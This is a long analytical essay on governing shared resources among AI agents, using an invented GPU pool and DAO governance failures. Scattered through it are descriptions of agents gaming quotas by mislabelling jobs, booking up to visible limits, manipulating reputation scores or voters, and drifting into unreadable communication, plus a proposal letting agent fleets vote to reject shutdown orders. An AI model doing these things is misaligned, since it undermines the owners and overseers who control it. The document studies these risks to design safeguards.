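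Suppose the pool exempts maintenance jobs from the daily limit, and the scheduler recognises them by a "job type" field that agents fill in. An agent that has used up its share can label its next training run "maintenance" and keep going. To prevent this, the owners allow only the pool's operator to start maintenance jobs, and they make the scheduler's own ledger the authoritative record of each agent's hours. An agent's allowance changes only when a new manifest is installed, the controller imposes a penalty, the day's capacity changes, or an owner signs a transfer of their own hours.

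Tracing permissions gets harder when material passes through several agents. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a guard that records which events led to which, including across agents, and applies rules to the entire chain. Unlike a guard that looks at one request at a time, such a guard could enforce a rule that no job may use data from C's private files, however many agents have summarised the data.

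A limit can also change behaviour just by being visible. In another part of the POLIS work, four agents shared 100 units of computing, and the system reduced any request above 30 to 30. When the agents could see this limit, some that needed less asked for exactly 30. Among agents told to maximise the group's welfare, this happened in 16 of 256 decisions, compared with 2 when the limit was hidden. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed reduced the count to zero. The same instruction appears next to the pool's 83.3-hour limit.

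Reid and colleagues go further and recommend hiding the trigger points of automatic brakes on shared resources, so agents can't game them. That may work for a platform whose customers trust it. But the pool's owners couldn't check a hidden limit, so they publish theirs and accept that some agents will book right up to it.

### Why a written ban worked here but not in the market

The detailed prompt's success is surprising because a written ban on collusion barely changed anything in the market experiment in *Institutional AI*. Neither study tested why the results differed, so any explanation is partly a guess.

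Under the detailed prompt in the delegation experiment, the models seem to have given up a lot of points to obey, if they were trying to earn points at all. An approved transfer earned 9 points and an unapproved one earned 10, so they could have obeyed and lost little. But they averaged only 6.24 points. Always keeping the work inside Alpha would have earned 6.25 on average, and always choosing the best permitted route would have earned more than 9. The models therefore seem mostly to have kept the work inside Alpha, as the prompt told them to, even when getting approval would have earned them many more points.

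Another possible reason is that collusion pays in every round, while a forbidden transfer pays only once. But as the previous section explained, the colluding firms may not have earned more than competing ones. The published results don't show whether the firms still believed that dividing the market was profitable.

The wording of the prompts is a better explanation. The market prompt told each firm to maximise its long-run profit, and the ban itself repeated that the firm should choose profit-maximising quantities. The delegation prompt addressed the conflict directly. It said that a more valuable outside specialist was no reason to send the file, listed the changes that did not lift the restriction, and told the model what to do instead. Violations fell from 27 with the short prompt to none with the detailed one, which is evidence that such detail helps, though it doesn't show which additions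 mattered.

It is also harder to tell when a firm has broken the ban on market division, because specialising in one product is a matter of degree, while sending a file to Beta is a single act. Even competing firms would have made more of their cheaper good. The ban set no threshold for "market division", so a firm could obey the ban as it understood it and still count as a severe colluder. This seems the most likely reason, and it would be easy to test by adding a number to the ban, such as a minimum output of each good.

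The studies also used different models, and the firms played many rounds with notes from earlier ones. In the pool, a detailed prompt gives agents the daily limit as a number, and the guard enforces it anyway. The prompt should at least reduce how often the guard refuses a request.

### When the agents have different owners

A company that owns every agent can run the guard itself. In the pool, A won't want B to decide which of A's jobs may run. Reid and colleagues explain why having each owner guard its own agents also fails. In their example, which is much like the pool, agents share a fixed daily supply of credits for an online service. Each agent uses the service freely, and the credits run out long before they reset. An organisation that holds its own agents back loses out to those that don't, so the limits have to come from the shared framework.

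Four kinds of host could run such a guard.

| Host | What it can stop | What gets past it | Whom the owners must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| One platform | any action that goes through its software | actions through other channels | the operator, its code and the operating system |
| A blockchain | payments and changes to records on the chain | anything that happens elsewhere | the contract's code, anyone who can replace it, and whoever reports outside facts |
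| Network quarantine | a listed agent's access to cloud services and networks | agents not yet on the list, or beyond the reach of cooperating providers | the authorities that write the list and the companies that apply it |
| Signed compute licences | computing beyond a budget or an expiry date | harm that needs little computing, and chips without the lock | whoever holds the signing key, and the chip's maker |

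A platform is the simplest choice, and the pool already has one in its scheduler, which handles every booking and can refuse one immediately. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a guard built into the software that runs an agent, lists what such a host must trust: the application around the agent, the enforcement code, and the operating system's file permissions and separation of processes. It treats the language model as an unreliable component that other people may manipulate through text. Nothing on the list protects against a dishonest operator, who could quietly let one owner's forbidden jobs through.

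A smart contract makes that kind of favouritism much harder, which is one attraction of systems like AgentCity that keep their rules on a blockchain. The contract can hold the owners' deposits and block any payment that the rules don't allow, but it can't directly control a processor. Some program has to read the contract and start or stop the jobs. If that program is the scheduler, the owners still have to trust it, though they now have a public record to check it against.

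### Cutting an agent off from the network

A platform cannot control agents that never use it. *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026) proposes to control such agents through the companies that connect and host them. This detailed proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. It has a single author, reports no trial and carried an expiry date of 30 July 2026. It seeks only "informational" status, which would not make it a standard. Internet-Drafts carry a notice that they should be cited only as work in progress.

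In the design, every agent runs on a "kernel" that it can't modify. The kernel intercepts critical operations, such as running code, using the network or starting new processes. If its stored policies don't already allow an operation, the kernel sends it to a regional authority, which can allow it, deny it or refer it to a human. For riskier agents, the kernel must run in tamper-resistant hardware.

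The rules for working offline depend on five tiers of risk. Chatbots and coding assistants can work offline indefinitely. A trading bot must check in every five minutes and can work offline for an hour on stored approvals. An agent that runs critical infrastructure can be offline for five minutes before it must fall back on a short list of safe operations.

The kernel restrains only agents whose operators install it. For other agents, the authorities would publish a signed quarantine list every 15 minutes. Cloud companies would refuse service to the agents on it, and internet providers would filter those agents' traffic. Aylward names the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google as enforcers but doesn't report that any of them has agreed. The draft relies on incentives to get operators to join. Certified agents would get cheaper insurance, limited liability and access to major customers.

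Quarantine can't refuse one booking and allow the next, and a fast agent can do a lot of damage in the 15 minutes between lists. Internet providers filter by network address, which an agent may be able to change. Many programs may also share an address, so blocking the address of one agent in the pool could cut off everything else its owner runs at that address.

The proposal also has an odd safeguard against a hijacked authority. If agents in the top two tiers receive an abnormal order, such as one to shut down a hospital, they can vote on whether to obey. If more than 75 per cent reject it, they ignore the order, restrict themselves to safe operations and alert a human review board. Aylward relies on signatures in tamper-resistant hardware to secure the vote. The signatures show which agents voted, but agents in one fleet probably run on the same model, so a single flaw or misleading message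 could lead them all to reject a legitimate shutdown. The restriction to safe operations limits the harm, as long as the kernel still works.

### Licences that a chip can check

Hardware can enforce a limit without contacting anyone. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a mechanism in which the people affected by an AI agent decide how much computing it gets, and the chip enforces their decision.

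Time is divided into periods. In each one, people who want the agent to run pay into one market, and people who want it stopped pay into another. They pay in a special currency that the agent itself can't hold. The mechanism turns the payments on each side into a support score:

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ is the first person's payment, c₂ the second's, and so on. Five supporters who pay 4 each produce a score of 100, while a single objector who pays 36 produces a score of 36. The supporters win, although they paid only 20 between them, because the formula rewards the number of people on a side as well as the money.

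An agent may start only if it is within certified safety limits, the supporters' score reaches a minimum, and that score exceeds the objectors' by a set margin. An agent that is already running needs only a smaller margin, so minor changes in support don't keep switching it on and off. The amount of computing it receives is

β = min(Γ, ρ(S⁺ − S⁻))

where S⁺ and S⁻ are the two scores and ρ is a function that rises with the difference between them (a sponsor can make it rise faster). Γ is a safety ceiling that outside evaluators set, and no amount of support can raise it.

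The governing authority then signs a licence that names the model, the computing budget, the period and the policy. The chip checks the signature, counts the computing the agent uses and stops when the budget or the period runs out. A separate hard limit in the chip prevents any licence from exceeding Γ.

This depends on many assumptions. The formula needs proof that each contributor is a different human being. If the lone objector poses as nine people who pay 4 each, the same 36 produces a score of 324 and beats the five supporters. The mechanism presupposes protection against this. It also needs chips with the right locks, and Chandra and colleagues point to prototypes of these. Whoever holds the signing key has the real authority, regardless of how the vote turns out. Chandra and colleagues suggest dividing the key among stakeholders' representatives or giving it to a regulator or an escrow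 agent.

A chip can prove which model ran and how much computing it used, but not whether it did any harm, so someone trustworthy has to decide that. The company that deploys the agent posts a bond, which goes to the people harmed if the agent causes damage during an authorised run. In return, the design caps the company's liability at the bond as long as the agent stays within its licence. The cap is meant to give companies a reason to join, but it would need a change in the law or a regulator's backing.

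The mechanism suits agents whose harm is reversible and grows with the computing they use. Chandra and colleagues rate shared scientific computing and allocating a city's or power grid's resources as strong fits, and rule out personal assistants and weapons. An agent that forges a single payment uses hardly any computing, so a computing budget wouldn't stop it. The work is purely theoretical and covers one agent. Its main theorem, that the decision follows the breadth and strength of support, assumes everyone knows how much the agent is worth to everyone else.

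According to the paper, the deepest problem is that the agent may influence the people who vote on it. Voters judge the agent partly by its past behaviour, so a capable agent could behave well in order to build support, or persuade voters directly. The paper proposes partial defences, such as basing compensation on verified outcomes instead of opinion, but offers no mechanism that provably withstands such manipulation.

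Licences would suit the GPU pool better than most collectives, since computing is what its members share. The licence names a model, but A's and B's agents may run on the same one, so it would also have to name the share whose budget the chip should deduct from. Because the chip works offline, nobody can recall a licence once it is in use. With daily licences, an agent that the owners suspend at nine in the morning could keep running until midnight. Hourly licences would reduce the delay to an hour at most but would take 288 signatures a day for twelve agents.

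If any two owners could sign licences, they could deprive the third of its share by withholding its licences, despite the clause that protects that share. To prevent this, the pool would have to issue licences for normal shares automatically unless the controller had recorded a penalty.

Three companies that know one another don't need all this. They make the scheduler the guard and hire an outside firm to run it under a contract with all three. Each owner receives a live copy of the log and compares it with its own record of what its agents requested and received. A dishonest operator could still favour one owner, but the others would have a good chance of noticing.

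### Locked down or loosely governed

The pool can hire an operator because its owners have agreed on common rules. Agents on the open internet often deal with strangers who have made no such agreement. Reid and colleagues describe two nearly opposite ways to deploy an agent there, in a report that does not commit the Australian government to any course of action.

An organisation can restrict its agent to a narrow task, a few tools and fixed procedures. For example, a shop's customer-service agent might answer only from approved documents and have no way to change an account. The organisation enforces these limits itself and treats everyone the agent interacts with as a possible attacker. This needs no cooperation from others, but the agent can do much less.

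The alternative is a general-purpose agent that takes part in what the report calls polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate in the same area. One might issue identities, another record reputations and a third list approved tools. The agent adopts their standards voluntarily and looks for other agents that have done the same. Some pieces already exist, such as Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. But no authority in such an arrangement can block an agent that never joined.

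The records these authorities keep can also be unreliable. If a reputation score is compiled from agents' reports about one another, the agents it is meant to constrain can change it, as they could the visible label in the delegation experiment. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners. If an average owner's agents all praised one another, each would have almost 90 favourable reports.

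Reid and colleagues list the missing pieces as open problems. Technical standards for agents' identities exist, but no widely trusted body issues those identities the way Let's Encrypt issues free security certificates to websites. There is also no reliable way to tell everyone that an identity is no longer valid. Making identities expire quickly helps, but agents that run for months must then renew them constantly, which is the same trade-off as with compute licences. Nobody is able to monitor whether a small group of agents is gaining disproportionate power across many platforms. Agents may also gradually adopt forms of communication that people can't read, and a human reviewer would then be unable to understand their logs.

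Stopping a failure that spreads between platforms may be the most urgent of these problems. If a faulty tool in a public directory misleads thousands of agents, each platform can pause only its own agents. To halt agents on every platform, operators would need to agree in advance on who may order the halt and how to restore earlier versions of whatever went wrong. No standards body has brought operators together to do this, and it is unclear whether an operator that halted everyone else's agents would be legally protected if the alarm was false.

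## Disputes, emergencies and changes to the rules

An operator needs a rule that permits halting everyone's agents in an emergency, but emergencies are often cases nobody wrote a rule for. Even a governance graph that covers every combination of its listed states and signals has no entry for an event that isn't listed. Suppose a faulty driver in the GPU pool corrupts everything that C2, one of owner C's agents, computed overnight. The manifest counts reserved hours, and C2 had reserved 80, so its share for the day is nearly gone even though it got no usable results. No clause covers whether C2 can get the hours back.

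The owners can add a clause about faulty drivers, but the next surprise will be something else. They also need procedures for surprises in general. An appeal has somebody decide a single case again, an emergency stop halts an activity before anybody has decided, and an amendment changes the rule for later cases. The invented owners agree on these terms:

| Procedure | Who may use it | On what evidence | Within what time | Who can reverse it |
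|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | an owner whose agent lost hours or received a penalty | the scheduler's log and everything the interpreter model read | file within 5 working days, ruling within 10 more | the arbitrator, if new evidence appears within 30 days |
| Stop one agent | the operator or any owner | a written reason in the log | ends after 4 hours | any two owners |
| Stop the whole pool | the operator together with one owner | signs in the log that harm is spreading | ends after 4 hours, or after 24 if two owners extend it | any two owners |
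| Amendment | any owner | the complete new manifest and a simulation of its effects | the waiting periods agreed earlier | any two owners during the wait, afterwards only another amendment |

C appeals and gets its 80 hours back from the pool's reserve. It then proposes an amendment so that the next agent that loses hours to a bad driver won't have to appeal.

### Who hears an appeal

An appeal takes days, so the rule must state whether a penalty applies in the meantime. The Cosmos community argued about this in 2023. Validators, the companies that run a blockchain's computers, put up deposits that can be taken, or "slashed", for misconduct. Some had signed conflicting blocks on the Neutron blockchain, apparently by accident. Blockworks' *Cosmos governance considers penalizing validators for Neutron standstill* reports that Neutron's founder wanted to spare validators who had meant no harm.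 Blockworks' *Cosmos community split on how to deal with ‘accidental’ double-signing* quotes a critic named Rodriguez, who would have preferred to "slash first, ask questions later". The same article describes a compromise in which the money would go into a community wallet until a committee decided.

The pool adopts the compromise. Forfeited hours go into the reserve at once, and the agent gets them back if its owner wins. Hours returned after a job's deadline are no use for that job, so the arbitrator can postpone a deduction if the owner shows that the job has a deadline.

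In AgentCity, the blockchain-based design described earlier, a human Override Panel hears disputes. It can freeze and unfreeze agents, order sanctions and amend the constitution. Ruan and Zhang require at least five members to take part and recommend seven. Nobody linked to a participating agent may judge, and no member may solely approve more than two decisions of the same type in a row. A two-thirds majority of the panel can take away a member's deposit.

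These rules are more definite than most, but it isn't clear how one member could be the "sole approver" of anything if five must take part. The people on the panel can also change the constitution they use to judge cases, although one would expect a design based on the separation of powers to keep those two powers apart.

Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough members would cost 67 to 80 per cent of the value of the mission the panel oversees, and they conclude that bribery would be irrational. The cost-of-control test used earlier for DAOs doesn't support that conclusion. If four of five members each stand to lose a $200,000 deposit, and a corrupt ruling can give the briber $1 million, the briber can pay them $800,000 and keep $200,000. The deposits deter bribery only if the bribed members would together lose more than the briber could gain from a ruling.

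Kleros, a court that has run on Ethereum since 2018, uses juries of token holders instead of named judges. People deposit the court's token, and the more they deposit, the more likely the program is to draw them as jurors. Jurors who vote with the eventual majority earn a fee, and the others lose part of their deposit. A losing party can pay to appeal to a jury with twice as many jurors plus one, so a jury of three grows to seven, then 15, then 31 with successive appeals.

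The payments rely on jurors who can't confer expecting one another to vote for the truth. But a juror who thinks the others will misread a technical case expects to earn more by voting with them. Anyone who buys enough tokens can also dominate the juries. If the jurors were AI agents whose errors had the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, going from three jurors to 31 would add the equivalent of less than half an independent vote.

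A design based on sociology separates judging from enforcement. The sociologist Talcott Parsons held that every viable society must secure resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) divides each of these four functions into four, giving 16 institutions that a society of AI agents should have. One interprets rules and judges disputes, while another handles membership and enforcement. In the pool, the controller that deducts hours would therefore not judge whether a disputed deduction was right.

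Ruan divides the 16 institutions into 64 functions and looks for them in the ecosystem around the OpenClaw agent software. Ruan finds at most 19 per cent of the functions, or about 12, and nothing that coordinates the institutions with one another. The figure rests on one author's yes-or-no judgments of public documents. Ruan also concedes that deceptive agents won't comply voluntarily, so enforcement has to withstand them. The scheme is most useful as a checklist for spotting missing institutions, such as a court.

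The pool's owners hire an arbitrator who is not on any owner's staff. The arbitrator reads the three-model panel's opinions before ruling but need not follow them. At the false-alarm rate assumed earlier, an innocent agent will have reason to appeal about once every three weeks, which one person can handle.

### The DAO and the two Ethereums

In 2016 The DAO, a venture capital fund without managers, lost about a third of its money, and its rules provided no way to recover it. Investors bought the fund's tokens with ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and were to vote on which projects to fund. The sale opened on 30 April and raised about 11.5 million ether, worth more than $150 million in late May. At one point the fund held nearly 14 per cent of all the ether issued by then.

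Investors who wanted to leave could withdraw their ether through a split. The fund's program sent the ether before updating the investor's balance, so the program receiving it could request it again before the first withdrawal had finished. The fund would then pay again from the same balance. A developer had pointed out the flaw, and by 14 June the members had fixes to vote on, but the fund couldn't pause itself while they voted. On 17 June an attacker used the flaw to take 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million.

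The ether went into an offshoot of the fund and, under the rules, had to stay there for at least 28 days. Volunteers used the same flaw to move much of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach, although no rule authorised this either.

During those weeks people argued about whether the attacker had done anything wrong. The DAO's terms stated that its code was the agreement and overrode any description of it in words. The program had paid out exactly as written, and an anonymous letter in the attacker's name claimed the ether as a legitimate reward. Others replied that no investor had agreed to be robbed and that a programming error wasn't a term of the contract. The terms also didn't specify which code counted. The DAO ran on Ethereum, which is itself a program, and the people who run Ethereum's computers can change it by installing a new version.

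Most of them did so on 20 July 2016. The new version moved the ether to an address from which investors could withdraw it. A change like this is called a hard fork because computers that install it and computers that don't end up with different ledgers. Computers without the new version kept the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still had the ether. People who owned ether before the split now had coins on both ledgers.

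Neither The DAO's contracts nor Ethereum's rules gave anyone the power to reverse the theft. An informal poll of ether holders favoured changing Ethereum's software to reverse it, but few took part and the result was not binding. The change took effect only because enough operators chose to run the new software.

### A day without the Cosmos Hub

Ten years later, validators used a similar unwritten power to halt a blockchain that nobody had attacked. In September 2026 an attacker bought a vote on Neutron with a proposal called "AI Agent Takeover", and some of the stolen money reached the Cosmos Hub, a separate blockchain. *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* (Toon, 2026) reports that the Hub's validators stopped it on 22 September and restarted it more than 24 hours later, at noon UTC the next day. Nobody could use the Hub in the meantime, although its own software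 was sound.

During the halt, the validators arranged to move the attacker's ATOM, the Hub's currency, to a wallet that several validator companies control jointly. White puts the amount at about 1.73 million ATOM. Toon, writing on the day of the restart, counted 1.2 million, worth over $2.2 million, and said another transfer was still due back.

Halting a network like the Hub takes less agreement than changing its ledger. Validators with more than a third of the voting power can stop the network by doing nothing, but restarting it with different balances takes more than two thirds.

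Neither Toon nor White mentions a rule that authorised the halt or the transfer. Seven years earlier, *ADR 008* (2019) had proposed an emergency power for the software behind Cosmos blockchains. It would let an elected response team switch off a type of message, such as all those that delegate tokens, but not move anyone's balance. Its status is still "Proposed".

The draft also shows how hard it is to specify such a power. Token holders could disband a corrupt team through a special proposal, which would suspend the team's powers as soon as somebody submitted it. An attacker could submit one and exploit a bug while nobody had the power to respond. The draft requires a large deposit, which a malicious proposer could lose, but this deters only thefts worth less than the deposit. Another clause lets token holders fine a member the team has suspended, but only if the vote finishes before the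 member withdraws their stake.

### Should emergency powers be written down?

Leaving emergency powers unwritten has advantages. There is no key for an attacker to steal. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, a study of 705 exploits and failures, count a built-in override as a drawback even if nobody ever uses it, because users have to trust whoever holds it. MakerDAO, for example, abandoned its emergency shutdown, which attackers might have triggered and which would have been very costly to carry out. An unwritten power can also be used in emergencies that nobody listed in advance. It needs broad agreement, so a few people can't easily use it in secret, and those who object may be able to leave, as the supporters of Ethereum Classic did.

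The main argument against unwritten powers is that nobody knows in advance who will get help. The DAO held about a seventh of all ether, so its failure threatened the whole network. In November 2017 an accident locked up more than 500,000 ether in wallets made by the company Parity, worth about three times what The DAO had lost. A proposal to rescue that ether failed. Unwritten powers also have no deadline, no appeal and no compensation for bystanders, such as the people who lost a day's use of the Hub.

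The case for writing the power down is stronger for AI agents. Ethereum's operators had a month to argue, and the Hub's validators already had ways to reach one another. A collective of agents can fail within minutes, at night, when the people responsible may not know whom to call. If those people leave a gap, agents may fill it themselves, as OpenAI's did. Even elaborate rule books often omit emergencies. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a specification for another blockchain, explicitly leaves them to coordination outside the system.

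Written rules cannot remove the power people hold outside them, since whoever controls the building can still cut the electricity. The pool's contract therefore also covers measures outside the manifest. Anyone who takes such a measure must log it within an hour, and the measure lapses after a day unless all three owners approve it.

### Councils with a shared key

The usual written alternative is a council whose members each hold a key to a shared contract that acts only if enough of them sign. Elem and Talmon examined 52 well-documented interventions. Keyholders such as a project's developers typically contained the damage in about 30 minutes, councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days or weeks. The success rate was 54 per cent for councils and 38 per cent for keyholders, but only nine cases involved councils. Votes had a success rate of 88 per cent across five cases, partly because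 validators had already frozen the money in some of them.

The paper compares possible arrangements by their expected cost:

standing cost + Σ Pr(h) × (T × D(h) + B)

The sum covers each kind of incident h. Pr(h) is its probability, D(h) is the damage it does per hour, T is the number of hours until somebody contains it, and B is the disruption the intervention causes for everyone else.

If a runaway agent blocks the whole GPU pool, it costs the owners $83 an hour. A lone keyholder who stops it in 30 minutes limits the loss to $42. A council that needs 75 minutes limits it to $104, and a three-day vote to $6,000. The lone keyholder saves only $62 more per incident than the council, which is too little to justify letting one company halt its competitors' work, so the pool requires two signatures for a full stop.

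Elem and Talmon count B only once, however long a pause lasts. This doesn't suit the pool, where each hour of a full stop wastes another $83, and it probably didn't suit users of the Cosmos Hub either. A specification should therefore limit how long a stop can last, as well as who can start it.

Narrow stops do less harm than broad ones. Halting one of the pool's agents for four hours wastes about $28 of computing time, compared with $333 for the whole pool, so a single owner may halt one agent. An owner who does so without good reason repays the hours from its own share. In Elem and Talmon's sample, narrow interventions were no less successful than broad ones. But a freeze has to block every way of moving the money. In November 2025 Sonic Labs froze a thief's account within two hours, but 78.5 per cent of the money still left the account because the freeze didn't cover signed permissions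 that another account could use.

Councils' powers differ greatly. ENS DAO's *Security Council* describes a time-limited body that can act against harmful proposals but can't make or amend them. ENS suggests eight members, any four of whom could act. The grounds for acting include an approved proposal that benefits only an attacker and "similar cases", which leaves members a lot of discretion.

Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a much more powerful council. Any nine of its twelve members, acting together, can replace core contracts immediately. The council used this power in April 2026, after a thief stole $292 million from a project called Kelp DAO. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council added a function that could impersonate the thief's address, moved 30,766 ether to an address that only a further governance decision can unlock,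 and then removed the function. Most members who replied to the announcement approved, but several asked for published criteria, and one pointed out that the same technique could impersonate anyone.

The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) dates the theft to the weekend, and the council didn't freeze the ether until late the following Monday. Reversing the freeze was much slower. Members first voted to release the ether in May, and Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO approves 70M ETH release despite court imposed restraining order* put the remaining votes and delays at another 35 days. If the council had frozen the wrong account, its owner might have waited more than a month for the money.

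Emergency powers also tend to outlast the emergency. Elem and Talmon give the example of Israel, which has repeatedly renewed its general state of emergency since 1948. Arbitrum's members voted to extend council terms from one year to two, as proposed by Frisson, in *[CONSTITUTIONAL] AIP*. Emergency powers can also expire too early. When an attacker exploited the exchange Balancer in November 2025, the team could pause its newer pools, but the power to pause some older ones had already lapsed.

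Elem and Talmon suggest letting emergency powers expire only once the code has passed set security checks, and requiring councils to seek reappointment regularly. The pool's owners vote each year on whether to renew their emergency rules. If they don't agree, the power to stop the whole pool lapses, but the power to stop a single agent remains.

### Amending the rules by breaking them

In October 2026 Abracadabra, the DAO that voted to close itself, lowered its quorum and used the new one in the same vote. Its first proposal to close, in late September, drew just over 100 million votes, short of the 3 billion quorum. According to Harrison, the second proposal repeated the first and declared a new quorum of 30 per cent of the tokens, or about 300 million. The members never voted separately on lowering the quorum.

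The proposer then cast 100 million votes, and an address labelled as the project's treasury cast another 296 million. The treasury had also paid for most of the proposer's tokens. Snapshot, the website that ran the vote, still displays the proposal as rejected because it applied the old quorum.

No vote could meet the quorum of 3 billion because only about a billion tokens existed, and the proposers couldn't contact the former team members who could change the setting on Snapshot. Even so, the DAO could have announced a separate vote on the quorum and left the treasury's tokens out of the count. AgentCity lets a proposal that misses its quorum return only once, and only with a "substantive amendment". Another gap in the specification is whether a lower quorum would count as substantive.

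Under the pool's rules, a change to the voting procedure applies only to later votes. To avoid a deadlock like Abracadabra's, the owners add a rule that if one of them answers no notices for 60 days, the other two can act without it on everything except its share.

Changing a rule should require more agreement than an ordinary decision, because anyone who can change a rule can take what it protects. The clause that protects each owner's share stops A and B from taking C's hours. If two votes could delete that clause, A and B could delete it and then vote to take the hours. Deleting the clause therefore requires all three owners to agree, and so does changing that requirement.

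Arbitrum DAO's written constitution describes how members can amend it. According to Dune's *Arbitrum DAO*, amendments in 2025 needed a quorum of 5 per cent of votable tokens, while other decisions needed 3 per cent. Both needed only a simple majority. An unopposed attacker would have paid only about two thirds more for the votes to pass an amendment than for the votes to pass another decision. When Arbitrum DAO later proposed a new way of calculating the quorum, it included the exact changes to the constitution's text, which Abracadabra didn't do.

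A high voting threshold can also keep a bad rule in place. With three owners, the only threshold above two votes is unanimity, which gives each owner a veto. The pool requires unanimity only to change the rules on voting, registration, appeals, emergencies and penalties, and the clause that protects shares. An owner that can't accept a veto may leave on 30 days' notice.

An amendment can also take effect while agents are partway through something it affects. Suppose B3 owes 800 hours, four for each of the 200 it took, and has served 500 of them when the owners reduce the rate to three. It owes another 300 hours under the old rule but only 100 under the new one. A forum post accompanying Elem and Talmon's paper, *Legitimate Overrides*, lists among its open questions how to make new rules apply only to the future.

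In the pool, the arbitrator judges an act by the manifest in force when it happened, which the fingerprint in the log identifies. If a later manifest sets a milder penalty, that penalty applies instead, so B3 owes 100 hours. Bookings made under the old rules remain valid for a week. An agent in the middle of a long job may still have the old limit in its prompt. For the first day, therefore, the guard refuses an excessive booking and sends the agent the new limit, but the controller doesn't record a breach.

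### Liability when nobody is named

Outsiders can have claims against a collective too, and if its rules don't name who is legally responsible for it, a court may have to decide. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American regulator, sued Ooki DAO, whose software let people trade with borrowed money. Its founders had run the business through a company and then handed control to token holders. The regulator said they did this because they thought it would put the business out of the authorities' reach. The founders and the company settled for $250,000.

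The DAO had no office or officers, so the regulator served the court papers through a chat box on the DAO's website and a post in its forum. A federal judge in California accepted this and treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people pursuing a common purpose without forming a company. Nobody appeared in court to defend it. In June 2023 the judge ordered the DAO to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down.

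This was a default judgment, so it leaves a lot unsettled, including who the DAO's members were. The regulator counted token holders who had voted. That definition would include a holder who voted against an illegal plan but not one who ignored the vote. Summer Mersinger, one of the regulator's commissioners, dissented, partly because she thought the definition would discourage people from taking part in governance. The penalty fell on the DAO, but people who run an unregistered business together can often be personally liable for its debts.

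A court treated a DAO similarly in 2026, after Arbitrum's council had frozen the thief's ether. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, wrote to the DAO's forum as the lawyer for people who had won damages against North Korea in American courts. A federal court in New York had authorised him to serve a restraining notice on "Arbitrum DAO". His clients wanted the ether because the suspected thieves were North Korean. Bankless' *Arbitrum faces restraining order as North Korea victims target seized KelpDAO funds* reports that Aave LLC, a company affiliated with a lending service, asked the court to lift the notice, arguing that thieves don't own what they steal.

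The DAO's members voted 91 per cent in favour of sending the ether to a recovery fund anyway, although the court order could still block the transfer, as The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) noted. Lee's *Arbitrum DAO’s Bid to Return $71.1 Million in Frozen Kelp Hack Funds* reported that some in the industry feared participants might be personally liable. The council's freeze had also allowed other people's creditors to try to claim the ether.

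An AI agent has no money of its own, so a claim over its vote would probably be made against its principal. In the pool, a court could treat a vote by B's agent as B's own, since B gave the agent a mandate. The owners' contract therefore makes each owner liable for its agents and names the operator to receive legal papers. The owners share the cost of claims over joint decisions in proportion to their hours, whether or not they voted, because charging only those who voted would give owners a reason not to vote. The contract binds only the owners, so an outsider can still sue whichever of them has the most money.

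## Testing a specification before relying on it

The pool's owners wrote their rules one part at a time, and nobody has yet seen the parts run together. If a test shows that the scheduler refuses an agent's 84th hour of the day, that is evidence that the code follows the written rules. It doesn't show that the rules keep the pool fair, because an agent can stay within its limit and still hold every processor from ten at night until two in the morning. It also doesn't show that the numbers are right. A penalty of four hours for each hour taken deters a disguised copy only if the pool catches at least one copy in four, and testing the code can't show how many the pool catches.

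These claims need different evidence. A programmer can check the code by comparing it with the text. To find out whether the text achieves its purpose, someone has to attack the rules or observe agents operating under them. The numbers have to be checked against measurements, preferably from the pool itself.

### What audits of DAOs missed

Testing only the code can miss many attacks, as a 2024 survey of attacks on DAOs by Feichtinger and colleagues at ETH Zurich shows. In 19 of the 28 incidents it covers, on four blockchains, the attacker needed no flaw in the code. Attackers used control of tokens in 14 incidents, human error or deception in nine, flaws in code in nine and bribery in four. Eight incidents combined several methods.

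Almost all the critical weaknesses that auditors reported were in code. In one such flaw, Keep3r Network's contracts did not properly subtract a member's first vote when the member voted again. But a contract audit would not have revealed that the treasury manager of another DAO, Wonderland, was a convicted criminal who had hidden his identity.

The comparison is a little unfair to auditors, because a flaw they find before launch never becomes an incident. The modest share of code attacks may partly reflect their success. The survey also found few critical weaknesses in audits. It collected incidents from the web and from experts, so it missed attacks that nobody noticed or reported. Still, an audit that covers only code leaves most of the known ways to take over a DAO untested.

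The survey names seven risk factors and examines them in 26 DAOs, using data from the end of March 2024.

| Risk factor | What the survey found |
|---|---|
| Voters stay away | about a third of delegated tokens voted, and 5 per cent of all tokens |
| Tokens are easy to buy | in 17 DAOs, two exchanges alone offered enough to make a proposal |
| The treasury is large | Ampleforth's was worth five times its delegated votes, even without its own token |
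| The settings are poor | several DAOs left a single block between a proposal and the vote |
| Votes are concentrated | in three DAOs, one delegate held most of the delegated votes |
| The code is uncertain | some contracts could create new tokens, which an attacker could misuse |
| Members are hard to reach | no DAO had a more reliable channel than X, Telegram or Discord |

Most of the takeovers of 2026 fit this pattern. Attackers won votes at BonkDAO, Term Finance and Neutron without needing a flaw in the code, and low turnout helped them at the first two.

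Hifi Finance was one of the 26 DAOs. In March 2024, less than 2 per cent of its tokens took part in votes, and it had no guardian to cancel a bad proposal. Three holders each had more tokens than all the delegated votes combined, so any of them could have taken control by activating their own tokens. If the researcher who reported the attack is right, somebody took control about two and a half years later.

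The survey would have made Hifi look safe on one factor, though, because it valued Hifi's treasury at zero. The attacker reportedly took about $1 million of users' collateral. The factor should therefore count all the assets a vote can affect, as the cost-of-control test does.

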